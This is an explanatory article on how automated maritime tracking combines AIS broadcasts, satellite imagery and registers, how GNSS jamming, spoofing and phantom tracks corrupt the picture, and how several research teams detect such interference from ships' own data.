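# AI situational awareness from contested open sources in conflict zones

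## What goes into an automated picture of ships in a war zone, and how does it go wrong?

Situational awareness is knowledge of what is present in an area, what it is doing, and what is likely to happen there next. For shipping, software now assembles much of this knowledge. It combines the position reports that ships broadcast by radio with satellite images, ship registers and material from the internet to make a single map of vessels, each with a name, a track and sometimes a warning flag. Machine-learning models find ships in the images, estimate a vessel's type from its movements, and pick out behaviour that looks odd. Navies, coast guards, insurers, oil traders and journalists use these maps.

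Most of this material is open, meaning anyone can receive it, buy it or look it up. In a war, some of the people who can affect it benefit when it is wrong. An army that interferes with satellite navigation to throw off enemy drones also disrupts navigation on nearby merchant ships. The operator of a tanker carrying sanctioned oil has a motive to make the ship appear somewhere else on the map.

Fusion means combining reports from several sources into one estimate of what is where. Suppose a radar satellite detects a hull about 250 metres long off a port, and a radio broadcast under a tanker's name gives nearly the same position within a minute or so. The radar doesn't show the ship's name and the broadcast could be false, but together they are decent evidence that the named tanker is there. The software has to decide whether both reports concern the same ship and, if so, how much weight to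 give each when estimating its position. Either decision can be wrong even when both reports are accurate, for instance when two similar tankers are a mile apart.

### What feeds the map

The main feed is the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position, speed and course by radio. Engineers developed it in the late 1990s to help ships avoid collisions, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, then made it compulsory. According to IMO's *AIS transponders*, the rule covers ships of 300 gross tonnage and above on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 and above on domestic ones, and passenger ships of any size. Crews must keep AIS on at all times, except where international rules protect navigational information. The rule does not cover warships or most small boats. Only about two percent of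 the world's 2.9 million fishing vessels carry AIS, according to *Considerations when using automatic identification system (AIS) data*, a guide from Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that publishes maps of activity at sea.

Large ships broadcast their position over AIS every two to ten seconds under way and every three minutes when stationary, according to the survey *AIS Cybersecurity* (Levy, Gudess and Hendler, 2026), but reception is much patchier. The U.S. Coast Guard's *How AIS Works* puts the usual range at sea at about 20 nautical miles, depending mostly on antenna height. Shore stations receive signals from ships out to roughly 80 kilometres. Satellites cover a radius of about 2,000 kilometres, but over busy water so many messages reach them at once that they decode fewer than usual, according to *What to expect from High Traffic Zones* by the data company Spire. Each satellite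 also receives signals from any one spot for only a few minutes before it moves on. The IMCS Network, which links fisheries enforcement agencies, warns that a satellite report can reach the officer who needs it minutes or hours late. AIS is therefore unreliable in a crowded strait with no friendly shore station nearby, even without tampering.

Ships broadcast AIS signals for free, but private companies own most of the receivers and sell what they collect, so a public map can lose a feed for commercial reasons. Global Fishing Watch lost its supply from the satellite company Orbcomm at the end of 2022. Global Fishing Watch's *Marine Traffic data added* records that it began filling the gap in January 2024 with data bought from MarineTraffic, a ship-tracking website. A comparison of traffic across those years would show changes that came only from the data supply. Other sites accept positions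 from volunteers with their own antennas. In December 2004, the IMO's safety committee condemned publishing AIS data on the web as a danger to ships and ports, but the trade still grew.

Satellites can image a ship without its cooperation. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellites send out pulses and build a picture from the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud, and steel hulls stand out against the water. Optical satellites take photographs and need daylight and clear sky. The European Space Agency gives away images of both kinds, from its Sentinel-1 radar and Sentinel-2 optical satellites. In Global Fishing Watch's 2021 investigation *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, the analyst Bjorn Bergman reported that Sentinel-1 covered any given place in Europe about every other day and reliably detected vessels longer than 50 metres, though rough seas could interfere.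 Sentinel-2 passed over less often but showed more detail, at a resolution of 10 metres. A ship travelling at 12 knots covers almost 600 nautical miles in two days, so the images show only moments of its voyage. Commercial operators sell sharper images but decide who can buy them.

Ships emit radio energy from their navigation radars and radios as well as from AIS. Sensors that detect these emissions can show that a ship that has stopped broadcasting AIS is still in the area. *Beyond AIS*, an article by Windward, a company that sells maritime intelligence to navies, lists radio detection alongside SAR and optical images for this purpose. An emission shows that a transmitter is on and roughly where it is, but not the ship's name. Companies and governments own the sensors, and customers usually get a detection rather than the raw signal.

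Ships' names come from registers. States list the ships that fly their flags, the IMO numbering scheme is meant to track a hull through changes of name and owner, and the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom publish lists of sanctioned vessels. These lists change over weeks or months, and their coverage is uneven. Global Fishing Watch's *Scientific study fuses multiple data sources to advance global understanding of vessel identity and behaviour* notes that registers cover vessels of 24 metres and longer much better than smaller ones. Some registers are fraudulent. In the second quarter of 2026, Windward counted 22 fraudulent registers and 275 internationally trading tankers broadcasting one of their flags.

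The least structured feed consists of online reports, such as news stories, ship-spotters' photographs, harbour webcams and social media posts. They arrive on no schedule, and nobody vouches for them as a group. But they can answer questions that no other source can, because a photograph of a ship at a quay often shows its name or hull number. Matt Smith of the trade-analysis firm Kpler told Scientific American, in *How Dark-Fleet Ships Use A Digital Trick to Disappear*, that officials can also draw on commercial sources such as port agents, ship brokers and lists of vessels waiting to load.

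A map based on AIS alone can leave out many ships. In a *Nature* study, Global Fishing Watch researchers found that about three quarters of fishing activity and a quarter of merchant traffic were missing from satellite AIS tracking, according to The Maritime Executive's *Study*.

### Systems in use

Global Fishing Watch runs a public system of this kind. In *Big Data, Research, and Analysis Resources for the Global Maritime Security Community*, Clavelle and Errhalt (2021) describe how the system combines vessel-tracking data, which give fine-scale movement, with satellite images, which can show any vessel above a certain size. Before the data are mapped, software filters out noisy or duplicate AIS reports and groups the rest into track segments, and a model classifies each vessel with the help of registers. The organisation warns that its map of the past can change, because the software redraws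 tracks if new evidence shows that two supposed vessels were one.

The U.S. Coast Guard runs a narrower government service, described in its *What is AIS?*, which compares the name, identity number, dimensions and ship type in recent broadcasts with IMO and American licensing records and highlights discrepancies. Among commercial systems, Lloyd's List Intelligence combines AIS signals received on shore, by satellite and on ships. It acknowledges in *Beyond the horizon* that satellite data alone are less frequent and suffer more from congestion. Windward adds images, radio detection and 15 years of its own records of ship behaviour. It promotes its product by arguing that no adversary can manipulate every sensor coherently at once. That is plausible, but the company offers no test of it, and a deceiver often needs to mislead only the source an analyst happens to have that day.

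### One position, from satellite to screen

A ship's position on the map starts with a satellite navigation system (GNSS), such as the American GPS. The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up and send out timed signals. A receiver on the ship compares their arrival times to compute its position, or fix. The signals are very faint by the time they reach the ship, so a transmitter on a nearby coast can overpower them.

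The fix goes to the ship's electronic chart and its AIS transponder, which normally takes position and time from GNSS. The transponder adds course, speed, heading and an identity that a person once typed in, then sends it all in a burst lasting about 27 milliseconds. According to Levy and colleagues, an ordinary position report consists of a message type, a 30-bit identity number called the Maritime Mobile Service Identity (MMSI), 113 bits of data, and a checksum. The checksum lets the receiver discard messages garbled by the radio link, but nothing in the burst proves who sent it or whether the position is true.

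Ships in range plot the message on their displays. Shore stations and satellites pass it to a data company, which may not record every message it receives. The company's customers merge it with other data streams, and the analyst sees a dot with a name beside it.

AIS data record where ships report themselves to be, as *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock et al., 2026) notes of the global data it searched for false positions. No one independently measures a ship's position at any stage between the satellite signal and the merged dataset. To rule out other causes of false positions, the team checked the satellite signal, receiver, transponder and merged dataset in that order. The stage where a fault occurs affects how many ships show errors together. A problem with the satellite signal affects every receiver in the area, while a faulty receiver or transponder corrupts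 one ship's track. Errors in the merged data can produce a track for a ship that was not transmitting.

### How the picture fails

| Failure | What appears in the AIS data | What a satellite image taken at that moment would show |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Many ships in one area lose their positions or drop out | Ships with no usable report |
| Area spoofing | Many ships jump together onto circles, lines or one point | Ships, but away from their reported positions |
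| Self-spoofing | One ship's track is false while its neighbours look normal | A ship away from its reported position |
| Phantom ship | A track, often a believable one | Empty water along the track |
| Borrowed identity | One identity number under changing names, or in two places | A ship in the right place, perhaps not the named one |
| AIS switched off | One ship's reports stop and later resume | A ship with no report |
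| Harmless fault | A constant offset, a typing error, a short gap | Usually an ordinary ship on an ordinary voyage |

Jamming drowns out GNSS signals, so receivers lose their position. Raymaker and colleagues treat the resulting gaps in ships' tracks as the sign of jamming, because a receiver without a fix has no false track to report. But gaps are weak evidence, since they also appear when a satellite moves out of range or a radio channel is crowded. Jamming is a more likely cause when many ships in one area lose their positions in the same minutes.

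Area spoofing replaces real positioning signals with counterfeit ones, so every receiver in the region computes a false position while appearing to work. In the AIS data the ships jump together, often into recognizable patterns. Off Russia's Black Sea coast and off China, ships appear to sail in near-perfect circles. Near Port Sudan in the Red Sea, their tracks snapped onto straight lines tens of kilometres long. The container ship *MSC Antonia* showed the same kind of line before it ran aground there in May 2025 and stuck for more than five weeks. Ships off Gaza appeared at an airport in Jordan. Raymaker and colleagues suspected spillover from air defence, since no mariner would believe such a position, but they cannot confirm this from AIS, which records the position a receiver computed and nothing about the signal behind it. In *AIS ship tracking data shows false vessel tracks circling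 above Point Reyes*, Bergman found ships that appeared to circle over the Californian coast when they were thousands of miles away.

A crew that sees its own ship circling on land knows that something is wrong. Todd Humphreys, who studies satellite navigation at the University of Texas at Austin, sees a greater danger in the false positions of nearby ships. He explains in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens* that every transponder in the area broadcasts its receiver's false position, so a captain's chart shows other ships in the wrong places. GPS also sets ships' clocks and regulates their radar equipment, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026). One bad signal can therefore affect several instruments that a crew might otherwise check against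 one another.

Public reports use the terms for interference inconsistently. Windward reports that "GPS jamming" affected 171,286 vessels in the second quarter of 2026, and that "injected positioning coordinates" produced 3.35 million false ship-to-ship meetings. Jamming, as researchers use the term, cannot make two ships appear side by side, which requires a false position, so the jamming figure probably includes some spoofing. *Scientific American* has used "spoofing" both for counterfeit satellite signals near Iran and for a tanker near Venezuela that deliberately broadcast a false position. Levy and colleagues use "AIS jamming" for drowning out the ships' radio channel, which leaves navigation unaffected. When the cause is unknown, "interference" is the safer word for any disturbance of GNSS signals, and a count of "jammed" ships is best read as a count of ships with some navigation trouble.

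### Why a tanker might prefer a false position to silence

In self-spoofing, a ship broadcasts false AIS data about itself while its navigation works. The tanker in the Venezuelan case, which US forces seized in December 2025, had done this in late October, reporting a position off Guyana when satellite images showed it near Venezuela. Global Fishing Watch found four tankers that did something similar in the Black Sea between January and May 2023. They broadcast positions near Bulgaria and Romania, sometimes for weeks, while they were about 400 miles away near the Kerch Strait, on their way into Russian ports.

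These ships belong to what officials and traders call the dark fleet or shadow fleet, tankers that move sanctioned cargo while concealing their identity, ownership or position. Raymaker and colleagues, drawing on earlier work about sanctions evasion, explain why such a ship transmits a false position instead of switching its transponder off. Insurers, ports and classification societies (the bodies that certify ships as seaworthy) treat a long silence as a warning sign, and a tanker in sanctioned trade still needs insurance and somewhere to dock. A false position keeps the record unbroken. It is meant for people far away who know only the satellite feed, and need not convince the pilot or the harbour master, who can see the ship. The tanker *Hyperion*, which the United States, the EU and the UK sanctioned in 2025 for carrying Russian oil, fits this account. Its false positions clustered around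 port approaches near Vladivostok, and other ships on the same route at the same time showed nothing odd.

This explanation is inferred from tracks and incentives, since nobody has published an operator's own account. A gap in a ship's broadcasts can have innocent causes, but a false track contradicted by a satellite image is hard to explain away. Samir Madani, a co-founder of TankerTrackers.com, a company that identifies tankers in satellite images, treats such a mismatch as near-certain proof of spoofing. A false track therefore works better for a smuggler against compliance software that flags long silences and never checks images, while silence is safer against an analyst with fresh pictures. According to Nautilus' *How Illegal Fishing Ships Hide*, Bergman thought in the early 2020s that most such manipulation went undetected. The total is very uncertain. Raymaker and colleagues estimated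 that 16 to 215 sanctioned vessels probably falsified their positions between late 2024 and early 2025, depending on how strict a test they applied.

### Ships that were never there

A phantom ship is an AIS track that no real ship produced. Bergman's 2021 investigation began with a trivial case in which groups of sailing boats appeared hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic, though antennas on shore had apparently received their signals. The boats came from simulated races on a website. Someone had fed them into a public AIS site, and they spread from there to paid services. Then the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* reported that nine Swedish navy vessels had appeared on AIS as if on manoeuvres in February 2021, and the navy confirmed that the positions were false. Bergman identified a pattern in the technical content of those messages, searched the global database for it, and found matching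 stretches of track for nearly a hundred American and European naval vessels.

The best-known phantoms are those of the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and the Dutch frigate HNLMS *Evertsen*. On 18 and 19 June 2021, ship-tracking sites showed both leaving Odessa, in Ukraine, and heading for the Russian naval base at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites* gives their closest apparent approach as two nautical miles from the base. Both ships stayed at the quay in Odessa, some 180 miles away, in view of a live webcam. Area spoofing does not explain the false tracks because, as *Who "Moved" the Position of a U.S. Navy Ship From Odessa* (Goward, 2021) points out, no other ships seemed to move. Bergman found a pattern in the false tracks, similar to the one from the Baltic, that distinguished them from the ships' real broadcasts.

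On 23 June, four days after the false voyage, *Defender* actually left Odessa and passed about 1.8 nautical miles inside the waters that Russia claims around Crimea. Russia said it had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path, which Britain denied. *Defender* broadcast AIS throughout the passage, and Bergman thought this had made things safer, since a forged track could otherwise have shown it closer to shore or manoeuvring aggressively. It remains unknown who made the false June tracks. Anders Puck Nielsen of the Royal Danish Defence College suspected they were meant to show the two crews that someone knew their plans, and spoke of "virtual naval diplomacy" (Bateman 2021, *HMS Defender*). Other suspected false tracks that month showed Russian warships entering Ukrainian and Polish waters, so which side was shown intruding does not point to one author.

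The evidence that these tracks were false is good where a satellite image exists. Bergman compared the tracks of 15 naval vessels with Sentinel images from the same moments. The images showed no ship wherever the messages had the suspicious pattern, and always showed a ship in the right place when the same vessels' messages looked normal. One track put the American survey ship *Bruce C. Heezen*, 100 metres long, in the North Sea on 18 September 2020, but the radar image of that spot shows only two much smaller trawlers nearby. Most of the other suspected tracks have no matching image, so they remain unconfirmed. Another clue is that only shore stations, never satellites, received the false tracks. One position near Kiel came through a station in Gdynia, more than 300 miles away and far beyond normal range.

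### Borrowed names, silence and honest mistakes

Some ships report their true positions under another ship's identity. One vessel, which Interpol pursued for illegally catching toothfish, mixed its identifiers with those of other ships but kept broadcasting accurate positions, which the Indonesian navy used to capture it. In AIS data, a borrowed identity usually appears as one MMSI whose name, call sign or flag keeps changing, or as one MMSI in two distant places. This complicates sanctions enforcement. When a sanctioned tanker's MMSI appears somewhere unexpected, the tanker may be broadcasting a false position or an unrelated ship may be using its MMSI, and AIS alone cannot establish which.

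A dark ship is one that is present but not broadcasting AIS. The term doesn't imply guilt, because crews also switch AIS off for their own security. Windward counted 3,137 prolonged dark periods among large cargo ships and tankers in the second quarter of 2026, seven times the number in the previous quarter. The company says some had legitimate reasons and a meaningful share did not, but doesn't say how many fall into each group. After a wartime jump of that size, going dark is weaker evidence of smuggling, since many more ships now have an ordinary reason to hide. The legal duty to transmit still applies, and in 2026 IMO extended it to cover VDES, a newer radio data system that ships may carry instead of AIS.

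Most errors in AIS come from faulty equipment, natural interference and crews' data entry rather than from smugglers or armies. Some transponders consistently shift or flip their coordinates, which puts ships in the Himalayas or over Antarctica, and Bergman calls these errors very easy to spot. Reflections off nearby surfaces can move a fix by a few hundred metres, and even severe solar storms move it by only tens of metres. Much of the rest comes from crews, who type in details such as the destination by hand. *Revision of the Revised guidelines* (2026), a proposal from European governments and shipping bodies that the IMO tighten its guidance on what crews enter, reports that 37 percent of 2,115 arrivals at Rotterdam, Europe's largest port, gave the port's standard code as their destination. The other 63 percent used more than thirty different entries, so software that treated a non-standard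 destination as suspicious would flag most ships arriving there. Arrival times also often come with no time zone, and draughts with no unit.

IMO's *Performance Standards for a Universal Shipborne Automatic Identification System (AIS)* (2024) begins to close some of the gaps in the equipment, and cites the dark fleet as one reason. It calls for a mechanism that detects when someone disables the set and prevents unauthorised changes to the data, and it lets only a manufacturer's agent alter the ship's IMO number. The standard applies to sets installed from 1 January 2029, so older ones will stay in service for years. It should make self-spoofing and borrowed identities harder, but it will do little about counterfeit satellite signals, which corrupt the position before the transponder receives it, and nothing about phantom tracks that enter the data on shore.

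## Can ships' own broadcasts reveal jamming and spoofing?

A single AIS message with a false position looks much like one with a true position, but a series of messages can reveal impossible movement, such as a ship crossing 300 kilometres of sea in a minute or sailing over land. Analysts can search for such movement without a satellite image or knowledge of the ship's true position.

Impossible movement by a single ship proves little, however, because its transponder may be faulty, two ships may share its identity number, or its crew may be lying. Park, Cho and Son (2026), in *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring*, checked two months of AIS data from 37,460 ships around South Korea. About a million reports did not fit the ship's own motion, and 76 ships had sent 86 percent of them. One ship reported stray positions in the same patch of sea on all 47 days it transmitted, while its neighbours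 looked normal.

Area spoofing, by contrast, makes the reported positions of ships with different owners, flags and equipment shift and recover together, which unrelated faults would rarely do. The methods described here all rely on this agreement between ships. The main weakness of the argument is that unrelated ships can also share a shore station or data feed, and a fault there can displace many of them at once on the map.

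In 2017 the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, publicised false ship positions across a wide area of the Black Sea, according to its *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026). The non-profit C4ADS then searched two years of ship tracks around Russia and Syria and found almost 10,000 instances of spoofing on more than 1,300 ships, as Goward reported in *Russian GPS spoofing threatens safety of navigation*. The instances correlated strongly with President Vladimir Putin's movements, which supported a common suspicion that the ships were affected incidentally by a system protecting him from drones.

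### Predicting where a ship should be

Raymaker and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology extended the search to the whole world. Their study, released in September 2026, covers a commercial feed from Spire that runs from late November 2024 to early February 2025. The raw feed held 379,416 ship identities, while the results cover "over 367,000". The team does not explain the difference, but it may be because they discarded transmitters that never moved more than half a kilometre, such as shore stations and moored vessels.

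For each ship, the program sorts the messages by time and predicts each position from the ones before. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard navigation method for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement. The filter describes the ship by its latitude φ, its longitude λ, and the rates φ′ and λ′ at which they change. It assumes that the ship keeps its speed and course for the interval Δt until the next message:

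predicted latitude = φ + φ′ × Δt

predicted longitude = λ + λ′ × Δt

A tanker heading due north at 12 knots, for example, gains 0.2 degrees of latitude an hour, so after five minutes the filter expects it one nautical mile further north. In matrix form, with x standing for the four numbers and z for the position in the next message, the model is

x(t + Δt) = F(Δt) x(t) + w

z(t) = H x(t) + v

The matrix F carries out the two additions above. H picks out the latitude and longitude, because the filter compares only those with the message. The random term w allows for changes of speed and course, and v allows for error in the reported position. When a message arrives, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the reported position:

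new estimate = prediction + K × (reported position − predicted position)

The weight K depends on how large the analyst assumes w and v to be. Raymaker and colleagues set their variances at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, which allows for position errors of roughly a kilometre. The filter restarts after any gap of more than seven minutes, because prediction error grows quickly with time.

The program then applies three checks to every report. A report fails if it lies more than 5 kilometres from the predicted position, implies a speed above 60 knots, or puts the ship more than one kilometre inland. Merchant ships sail below 30 knots and fast patrol craft reach 35 to 45, so the 60-knot limit is well above normal speeds. The 5-kilometre limit leaves plenty of room for ordinary errors such as reflected signals. In the raw data, 98.5 percent of reports fell within that limit, but 36 percent of ships had at least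 one report outside it.

The program therefore looks for persistent anomalies. It slides a 30-minute window along the track and opens an "episode" when at least 70 percent of the window is anomalous. The episode ends only after 120 clean minutes in a row.

The rule probably misses some spoofed ships because the filter keeps updating from false reports, a cause the team does not discuss. A ship that jumps once and then moves smoothly along a false course at normal speed will soon match the filter's predictions again, and it may never reach 70 percent unless that course runs over land. The rule works best on tracks that keep jumping between true and false positions.

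### Finding ships that agree

The program next compares ships. For each episode, it draws a "jump line" from the ship's last normal position before the episode to its first normal position afterwards, and marks a point wherever the lines of different ships cross. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN then groups the points wherever at least five lie within 50 kilometres.

The 50 kilometres come from the reach of a transmitter on the ground. Radio of this kind travels roughly in a straight line, so the curve of the Earth limits it to about

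d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights in metres of the transmitter and of the ship's antenna. A transmitter 10 to 100 metres up and an antenna 10 to 30 metres above the water give 26 to 64 kilometres. An airborne transmitter would reach further, and the algorithm might then split its footprint into several zones.

The program labels a ship "self-spoofed or faulty" and drops it if its episodes don't overlap with any other ship's. It separately labels an MMSI with changing names or flags as one that several ships probably share. The remaining episodes form the zones.

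### Thirty-one zones and two ways of counting

The search produced 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, less than one percent of those examined, with a total of 31,328 hours. The median episode lasted 40 minutes. The episodes formed 31 zones, and Raymaker and colleagues sorted these into three grades:

- "Corroborated", for 13 zones with a distinctive pattern and outside evidence of spoofing, such as incident reports or earlier spoofing in the region. They include the Black Sea, the Red Sea off Port Sudan and the coast off Gaza.
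- "Newly identified", for nine zones with a distinctive pattern but no outside report. They include the Gulf of Mexico, the Panama Canal and the Canary Islands.
- "Suggestive", for nine zones where several ships misbehaved together but the pattern was less clear. Most lie on rivers in China and Russia.

Patterns in ships' reported positions affect the grades because few natural faults produce neat shapes. Ships appeared to move in straight lines in 14 zones and in circles in 11. Georgia Tech (2026) mapped some of the Black Sea circles, which ships appeared to sail while they were hundreds of miles away. The test for a circle is loose, though, because a zone qualifies if the positions of just one ship fit a circle with a radius between 200 metres and 50 kilometres. The team is also generous in calling all 31 zones "persistent", since nine of them consist mainly of a single burst shorter than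 three days.

The count of affected ships depends heavily on the counting rule. The lower bound includes only ships that met the 70-percent rule, while the upper bound includes every ship with at least one failed check.

| Area | Grade | Ships, lower bound | Ships, upper bound | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Sea | Corroborated | 902 | 2,297 | 2.5 |
| Israel and Red Sea | Corroborated | 58 | 1,002 | 17 |
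| Canary Islands | Newly identified | 7 | 403 | 58 |
| Panama Canal | Newly identified | 9 | 559 | 62 |
| Gulf of Mexico | Newly identified | 13 | 1,196 | 92 |

These bounds come from two counting rules and are not a statistical confidence interval. More than a third of all ships in the feed had at least one report far off the predicted path, so a busy waterway might show an upper count in the hundreds without any spoofing. The Black Sea figures are more trustworthy because hundreds of ships there pass the strict rule. In the Gulf of Mexico, nearly all the evidence for spoofing is the pattern of the jumps.

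Raymaker and colleagues tested for false alarms in 22 of the world's busiest ports, choosing ports with no reported spoofing. The median share of ships flagged was below 0.1 percent. Hamburg had the highest share, at 0.8 percent (11 of 1,373 ships), and the team traced these flags to ships that shared an MMSI. This suggests that heavy traffic alone doesn't set off the method. But Hong Kong was one of the 22 ports, with 5 of 5,900 ships flagged, and one of the 13 corroborated zones centres on the waters beside it, so a low rate in a port doesn't rule out spoofing nearby.

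The team also varied its settings. All 31 zones remained when it set the 5-kilometre limit anywhere from 2 to 10 kilometres, but only 17 remained when it raised the 70 percent setting to 90 percent. It compared each run with its own original map, so the test measures how stable the zones are but not how many are real.

By design, the method misses displacements under 5 kilometres, episodes under 30 minutes, windows in which fewer than 70 percent of reports fail, and interference that affects only one ship. An attacker who dragged ships slowly off course could stay within all these limits. The method also ignores jamming. Raymaker and colleagues conclude that their total is a lower bound on spoofing worldwide, but that follows only if few of the zones are false alarms. They have no confirmed cases with which to measure a false-alarm rate. The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2027 security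 conference raised the same concern.

### The grounding of the *MSC Antonia*

On 10 May 2025, the 304-metre container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea near the Eliza Shoals while sailing from Marsa Bashayer in Sudan to Jeddah in Saudi Arabia (Schuler, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, 2025). Beforehand, its AIS track had jumped around, once to a place about 80 kilometres inland (Maritime Risk International, *Spoofing grounding*, 2025). Pole Star Global, a ship-tracking company, concluded that counterfeit signals had given the crew a false position.

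Raymaker and colleagues found the same displacement in their older data. On 21 January 2025, 109 days before the grounding, the reported position of the bulk carrier *Charmous* jumped onto a straight line running out from Port Sudan. The positions of at least 11 other ships within 50 kilometres did the same at overlapping times. The January lines matched the latitude of the *MSC Antonia*'s false track to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about one metre. Unrelated faults would be very unlikely to match that closely, so this is good evidence that the same source was active on both dates.

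They also say that nobody had documented this earlier activity, which is not quite right. On 9 April, a month before the grounding, Marine Link's *Windward Tracks Change to GPS Jamming Hotspots* (2025) reported Windward's count of more than 180 affected ships off Sudan in the first quarter of the year, up from none in the quarter before. Windward's *Top 5 Geopolitical Disruptions* also described a shift in the patterns from circles to straight lines. Windward's *Major Anomaly Detected! GPS Jamming off Sudan’s Coast* reports that the company's software at first misread the interference as a surge of slow-moving ships off Sudan, and that analysts recognised the cause from the artificial shape of the clusters.

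Raymaker and colleagues argue that continuous monitoring could warn mariners about such zones. The Red Sea case partly supports them, since the zone was visible months ahead. But warnings already existed. The day before the grounding, UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), a British office that passes security reports to merchant ships, said that several vessels had reported interference lasting hours. A better map would have helped only if it had changed what the officers on the bridge did.

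The cause of the grounding is still an inference. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* noted that the shipping company had not confirmed spoofing and that the source was unknown. The AIS data make it very likely that the ship's receiver computed false positions, but they do not record which instruments the officers were using or whether the officers had noticed the problem.

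The interference zone persisted after the accident. On 21 May 2025 EUNAVFOR ASPIDES (2025), the European Union's naval mission in the Red Sea, advised ships between Port Sudan and Jeddah to consider fixing their position by traditional, non-electronic means. In the third week of January 2026, a year after the *Charmous*'s reported position jumped, UKMTO (2026) still rated interference at Port Sudan as critical.

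### The tanker *Hyperion*

Disagreement between ships can also be evidence of spoofing. The sanctioned tanker *Hyperion* broadcast false positions near Vladivostok that formed circles on land during voyages carrying Russian crude oil to China. Because nearby ships' tracks looked normal, Raymaker and colleagues classed this as self-spoofing.

Isolation alone does not show that the ship spoofed its own position. By the study's rules, a lone ship with a stable identity and a high rate of failed checks counts as a faulty transmitter. The evidence against a fault in this case comes from outside the AIS data. The ship is under sanctions, and it gave the false positions while approaching port, where a sanctioned tanker has most to hide. Area spoofing is another possible explanation, since circles are a familiar sign of it in Russian waters and C4ADS had found spoofed ships off Vladivostok years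 earlier. A weak or brief transmission might have affected only this ship. Self-spoofing is still the better explanation, because the false positions recurred and the neighbouring ships stayed normal.

### A stricter test that still fails in Amsterdam

In *SeaSpoofFinder*, Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026) describe a public tool they built on the same principle but with different rules. It uses a feed from shore stations. The team chose a feed with as little filtering as possible because some data providers delete the implausible positions that such a search needs. The tool collected data from mid-December 2025 to mid-February 2026.

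SeaSpoofFinder requires at least two ships to jump from the same area, typically 10 kilometres in radius, to almost the same point, typically within 10 metres. Raymaker and colleagues accept looser agreement, provided the jump lines cross in the same region. SeaSpoofFinder's stricter test suits a transmitter that gives every receiver the same false position, but it could miss one that scatters ships along a line or around a large circle.

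The tool found repeated events around Kaliningrad and St Petersburg, in the Black Sea near Novorossiysk and Sevastopol, and near Murmansk. The reported positions of ships in Haifa harbour jumped to a point near Queen Alia airport in Jordan, which had appeared in the other team's data a year before. On 26 and 27 December 2025 the tool also detected circular tracks in Moscow, apparently from vessels on the river. The two teams used different data and rules but agree on the Black Sea and the waters off Israel, which makes the results for those zones the most secure in this field.

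Winkel and colleagues also noticed that false circles, unlike real ones, are smooth, and several ships appear on the same one. Near Haifa they found ragged circles, each belonging to one ship, and attributed them to ordinary manoeuvring or fishing.

The principle breaks down in Amsterdam, where the tool flags many events in a pattern that seems to recur daily, and some ships appear to jump to Africa. Winkel and colleagues attribute at least some of these events to a data fault in which a ship's position reverts to its port of departure. When the fault affects several ships from the same port, they appear to jump together and pass both stages of the test. The team therefore recommends that a person review the results.

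The two teams treat jumps that run almost exactly north–south or east–west in opposite ways. SeaSpoofFinder discards them because an error in one coordinate would produce them. The Gulf of Mexico zone consists of such jumps, and Raymaker and colleagues count their cross shape as evidence of spoofing. On 31 December 2024 the reported positions of almost 200 ships jumped along these two axes, some by thousands of kilometres. The same event appears in public AIS data from the United States government, which makes a fault in Spire's processing less likely. But a single counterfeit signal would normally move ships' positions towards a common place, and these positions kept one coordinate and changed the other. The timing suggests a shared cause, but spoofing is only one candidate, so the grade of "newly identified spoofing" is too confident for this zone.

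### Listening for silence

Jamming leaves no false track to test, so Park and colleagues look for gaps in ships' broadcasts as well as false motion. They used 966 million messages from South Korea's national AIS archive for November and December 2024, when the South Korean military announced jamming that affected ships and aircraft.

The program first filters out two faults in the radio and data chain that can look like interference. The first is a single identity number (MMSI) transmitting from two distant places at once. The program deletes such reports unless other identity numbers nearby show the same thing at the same time, which would suggest spoofing. The second is stale data. In one example, a relay resent a ship's position, speed and course 57 seconds later with a new timestamp, which made the ship seem to jump backwards. The program deletes an exact repeat if the ship reports that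 it is moving. About a third of all ships had at least one stale message, so a detector that skips this step could raise many false alarms.

To detect false motion, the program runs two models side by side, one for ships on a straight course and one for ships that are turning, and flags apparent speeds of 30 metres a second (58 knots) or more. To detect silence, it works out each ship's usual interval between messages and flags any gap longer than both 60 seconds and three times that interval. By this rule, 65 percent of ships had at least one suspicious gap.

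The clustering then discards nearly all of these signs. A cluster needs at least five signs, with neighbouring signs within 10 kilometres and 30 minutes of each other. It must involve several ships, and at least 60 percent of the ships in it must be affected. Silence counts only if messages from ships outside the area are still arriving; otherwise the program attributes it to the receiving system. This left 48 events consistent with spoofing, on 134 ships, and 98 consistent with jamming, on 340 ships.

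The published examples are modest. On 2 December 2024, two of three ships within about 2 kilometres of each other appeared to jump sideways repeatedly by some 200 metres over five and a half hours. Raymaker and colleagues would not have flagged these jumps, because their threshold is 5 kilometres and they attribute errors of a few hundred metres to reflected signals. On 26 December, signals from five ships southwest of the island of Jeju disappeared together for 16 minutes, while signals from 356 other ships within 150 kilometres were still received. That is better evidence of a local cause, though a patch of poor reception could look similar.

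A transponder that loses its satellite fix may keep transmitting, with a code for "position not available" in place of coordinates. The code lies outside the valid range of latitude and longitude, and Park and colleagues delete all reports outside that range before their analysis. Some of the ships they count as silent may therefore have been transmitting the most direct sign of jamming that AIS can carry.

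Like the others, this team could not calculate how often it was right, because the military's announcement did not give times or places precise enough to match individual events. Park and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 44 studies that looked for anomalies in AIS data, and report that none of the studies had checked its results against confirmed interference.

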